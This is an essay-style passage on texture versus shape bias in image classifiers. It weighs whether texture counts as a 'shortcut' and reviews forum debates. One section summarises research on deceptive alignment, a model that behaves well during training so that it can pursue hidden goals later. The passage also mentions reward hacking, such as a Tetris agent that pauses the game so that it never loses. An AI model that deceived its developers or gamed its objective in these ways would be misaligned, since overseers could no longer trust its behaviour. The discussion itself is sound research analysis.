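In response to these results, the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether the invisible patterns belong to the objects or are artefacts of how a network processes images. Lens flare, for example, is an artefact of the camera's optics, but it can still help someone predict where a bright light was. Predictive success therefore does not prove that a feature is a property of the thing photographed, and Buckner called for a theory of how such artefacts arise in deep networks. By this distinction, the hide in a photograph of an elephant is not an artefact. The hide that style transfer adds to a picture of a cat may partly be one, because the procedure builds it from the features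 of another ImageNet network.

### Four tests and three cases

These arguments suggest at least four tests for whether a cue is a shortcut: whether the designers meant the network to use it, whether it still works under new conditions, whether it has a real connection with what makes the label true, and whether people use it. The table applies these tests to a network that recognises a cat in an ordinary photograph by its fur, one that labels a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant, and one that recognises a cow by the grass behind it.

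| Test | Fur on a cat | Elephant skin on a cat's outline | Grass behind a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Not a shortcut | Undecided | Shortcut |
| Transfer to new conditions | Depends on the conditions | Undecided | Shortcut |
| Connection with the label | Not a shortcut | Undecided | Shortcut |
| Human use | Not a shortcut | Shortcut | Mostly a shortcut |

Fur is an acceptable cue if the test is what the designers intended. The ImageNet competition's organisers added dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and coats help to tell breeds apart. Nobody asked for a system that names animals by outline alone. Few designers would want a system to treat grass as evidence of a cow. The organisers expressed no intention about images that combine a cat's shape with an elephant's skin.

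A network that relies on grass to recognise cows does well on new pastures but fails at the beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues cite cases of this failure, and another in which a network described an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. A network that relies on fur can recognise a cat at the beach but not in a line drawing, so whether fur passes a test of transfer depends on which new conditions one chooses. Fine surface detail does not necessarily transfer badly. Gavrikov reports a surprising correlation between generalisation and a bias towards high frequencies, the finest detail in an image. For the image of a cat with elephant skin, one must decide what the right answer is before scoring the network's answer.

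Fur and grass differ most clearly in how they are connected to the label. Fur is part of a cat, whereas grass is part of a cow's surroundings, and a cow in a barn is still a cow. This distinction does not favor shape over texture, however, because a cat is still a cat when it is hairless or curled into a ball. In the composite picture, the outline came from a photograph of a cat and the skin from a photograph of an elephant, so each cue is a real feature of the animal its label names.

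People can recognise fur, although Burgert and colleagues' participants hardly needed fine texture to name ordinary photographs. Participants in the 2018 experiment overwhelmingly went by shape when it conflicted with texture, so human use is the only one of the four tests by which the elephant skin is clearly a shortcut. Grass is a less clear case because, according to Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, people recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but their answers suffer much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing.

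In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone gave a reason to be careful with this last test. He drew on cognitive science's distinction between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it demonstrates under particular constraints). He argued for "species-fair" comparisons, which put people and machines under similar constraints. The cue-conflict experiment falls short of that standard. People saw each image for a fifth of a second with eyes that blur fine detail, and a similar blur raised OpenCLIP's score to theirs. The networks could answer only with an ImageNet class, so even one that represented both cues perfectly could not output "a cat with elephant skin".

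Whether people use a cue is also a doubtful standard for deciding whether it is a shortcut. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, people overlooked cues that predicted the answer better than shape did. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues point out that designers of medical and safety-critical systems may want to improve on human performance instead of reproducing it.

### Why ImageNet's labels do not settle the case of the elephant skin

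Crowd workers confirmed what each ImageNet photograph showed. In those photographs, an animal's outline and skin almost always belong together. Let $s$ be the class that the shape indicates and $t$ the class that the texture indicates. If $s$ and $t$ both matched the label in every training image, the rules "answer $s$" and "answer $t$" would make no errors, and the labels would give no reason to prefer either. The probability of "cat" given a cat's shape and an elephant's skin would be undefined, because that combination would never occur.

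Real photographs are less tidy, and a classifier can weigh both cues. Assume that cats and elephants are equally common, that each cue is nearly always correct, and that mismatches in shape and texture are independent within a class. Then, approximately,

$$\frac{P(\text{cat}\mid s=\text{cat},\,t=\text{elephant})}{P(\text{elephant}\mid s=\text{cat},\,t=\text{elephant})} \approx \frac{P(t=\text{elephant}\mid\text{cat})}{P(s=\text{cat}\mid\text{elephant})}$$

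The more probable label for an image with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin depends on which mismatch is rarer. If one cat in 10,000 had skin like an elephant's and one elephant in 100,000 had an outline like a cat's, "cat" would be ten times as probable as "elephant", and reversing the rates would reverse the odds. ImageNet has about 1,280 training photographs per class, far too few to distinguish such rates.

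Someone who favours shape can argue that "cat" is the better guess for an image with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin, because paint, mud and costumes change an animal's surface, while hardly anything gives an elephant the body of a cat. This is a good argument, and probably close to how an adult would justify the answer, but it relies on knowledge about paint and bodies that the labels do not contain. Standard training may even favour texture, because random crops often cut off an elephant's outline and leave its hide.

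### Whether "loophole" is the right word

A loophole lets a system satisfy the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues mention an algorithm that should have learned to play Tetris but instead learned to pause the game so that it never lost. By contrast, a network that recognises elephants by their hide satisfies both the letter and the purpose of its objective on ordinary photographs. It was trained to give the correct class a high score, which it does, and anyone who wants to know what such a photograph shows gets the right answer.

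The argument that texture is a shortcut rests on a broad view of ImageNet's purpose. Researchers used ImageNet to measure object recognition in general, and its photographs from Flickr and search engines are only a sample of what that covers. A system that can recognise elephants should also recognise one in fog, in a drawing or covered in mud. On this view, a network that relies on texture can score well on accuracy while lacking part of the ability the score was supposed to measure. The usual test could not reveal this, because the validation photographs came from the same source as the training photographs and contained the same reliable textures. BagNet-33 did well on that test using only patches 33 pixels wide, so a high score does not guarantee the wider ability. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues compare this to a multiple-choice exam in which a pupil who has memorised the chapter outscores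 one who has tried to understand it.

This argument is convincing about the benchmark but less so about texture, because networks that use shape also fail under changed conditions. Training only on stylized images made ResNet-50 less robust to defocus blur, and training on edge maps made Mummadi and colleagues' network use shape more without making it more robust. If such failures were enough to make a cue a shortcut, nearly every trained network would be using one, so it is more exact to describe the problem as poor generalisation.

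The word "shortcut" fits better where success is weak evidence of the ability in question. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues describe one such case, a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and made reasonably good predictions from how common pneumonia was there, but it had learned little about lungs. An elephant's skin texture, by contrast, is a property of the animal being classified.

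### Data or inductive bias

The finding has also served as evidence in debates about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, an edited talk on the AI Alignment Forum, evhub (2022) considers a model that behaves well during training only so that it can pursue other goals later. During training, such a model would act exactly like one that shared its developers' goals. evhub concludes that the outcome of training depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

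The talk illustrates this with an example from Ajeya Cotra. A network is trained to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another, then tested on the same shapes with their colours swapped. It could classify them by colour or by shape. According to evhub, it always classifies by colour, because a colour detector is simpler to build through gradient descent, the standard training procedure.

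A commenter called TurnTrout objected that networks prefer texture more because of the data than because texture is easy to implement. TurnTrout argued that random crops are usually too small to contain a consistent shape but still contain a consistent texture. A network modelled on primate vision also preferred texture, which counts against an explanation specific to convolutional layers. With more natural crops, networks "reliably learn to generalize based on shapes". evhub replied that one cannot meaningfully say whether the data or ease of implementation matters more, because fixing only one still allows a system to learn essentially any algorithm. The relevant bias need not be unique to artificial networks, since people and networks probably share a preference for simplicity.

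Hermann and colleagues' experiments, which appear to be the source of TurnTrout's facts, support much of the objection. Changes to the training images affected ResNet-50's shape-bias score more than any change of objective or architecture they tried. But TurnTrout overstates the effect of cropping, because centre crops alone did not make the network favour shape.

However, the disputed passage was about colour, which crops preserve along with texture. In Hermann and Lampinen's trained networks, colour was much easier to recover than shape, as evhub would expect. But Ritter and colleagues' ImageNet network matched objects by shape more often than by colour, so "always" is too strong. The network presumably did so because colour is a poor guide to many ImageNet classes.

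evhub's reply is correct as a matter of logic, since no dataset determines a rule without some bias in the learner. It does not make TurnTrout's comparison meaningless, because one can hold the learner fixed and measure how far a change in the data moves the result. The best argument on TurnTrout's side is that apparent ties in the data may not be ties at all. Whole photographs seem to support shape and texture equally, but the crops that the network actually receives favour texture.

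On deceptive alignment, evhub could make a stronger argument. Anyone who wants a network to use shape can add training images in which shape and texture disagree. A deceptive model would behave well on every training example its developers could devise, so more examples of good behaviour would not distinguish it from an aligned model. Texture bias is therefore an imperfect analogy for the case that worries evhub most.

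### Whether scale removes the preference

A second debate took place under *ironing out the squiggles*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong about adversarial examples. The post describes the view of Ilyas and colleagues in terms of software testing: "the program is fine", and if the tests did not imply the behaviour people wanted, the tests are at fault. It also describes a result that suggests a defect in learning. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. The network made no errors on 10 million random samples, yet most axes of its decision boundary were in the wrong place, so it would misclassify some points.

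Work by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, which the post also describes, gives more support to the idea that training can bring networks closer to people. They altered images to fool adversarially trained networks and found that the alterations changed people's answers too. These alterations measured at most 30 on a scale where two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. Random alterations of the same size had no effect on people.

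Wei Dai was more pessimistic in the opening comment, arguing that networks give too much weight to fine detail and handle contradictory evidence badly. The first problem suggests that their inductive bias differs from that of people. The second shows when the fine detail and the overall shape disagree and the networks still answer confidently. Wei Dai thought that adversarial training treats the symptoms without fixing the underlying problem.

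The cat with elephant skin supports the complaint about contradictory evidence. In the 2018 illustration, Geirhos and colleagues report that ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 81.4% to "Indian elephant" when shown only the elephant hide. Adding the cat's outline reduced this to 63.9%, but most of the difference went to a lemur, and no kind of cat received more than a tiny fraction of a per cent.

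Another commenter replied that the emphasis on fine detail disappears at scale and seems specific to convolutional networks, citing the 22-billion-weight transformer with a shape-bias score of 87%. In a follow-up comment, a reader asked whether scale itself had caused the change, or whether researchers had been adjusting designs and training to raise that score while building larger models. The reader added that if the first transformative AI systems learned the wrong values because of a different inductive bias, a solution ten years later might not matter much. The commenter who had cited the transformer answered that people had predicted the effect long before anyone could afford to test it, and that larger models of different designs should become more alike. That commenter accepted that adversarial examples would remain, but expected them to look less strange to people.

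The large transformer differed from earlier networks in much more than size, so the doubt about the cause was well founded. Hermann and colleagues' local-attention network and small transformers trained on ImageNet also favoured texture, which shows that the preference is not specific to convolution. The optimists are right that the low shape-bias scores of 2018 were not a permanent limit. But a high score would not resolve Wei Dai's concern about contradictory evidence, since a model can score 87% and still answer confidently when it should be uncertain about the image.

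### "Shortcut" in recent papers

Researchers still call texture a shortcut. In 2026 Anilkumar Girija and colleagues called their method for suppressing texture *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, and Park and colleagues used the term for networks that relied on artificial textures laid over small photographs. The term is easier to justify in Park and colleagues' experiment than for the fur and hide in ImageNet photographs, which researchers did not add. Park and colleagues added the textures themselves, decided in advance that the photographed object was the right answer, and tested the networks on images where the texture and the object indicated different answers.

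Şirin and colleagues also used the word "shortcut" for the opposite of texture bias, a reliance on brightness and broad shapes at the expense of texture. Which cue counts as a shortcut therefore depends on the task, as one would expect if intention is part of the definition.

Doshi and colleagues argued in 2025 that "forcing an artificial choice between shape and texture" may not be the way to achieve robust and human-like vision. They recommended designs and training methods that combine local texture with the overall arrangement of an object.
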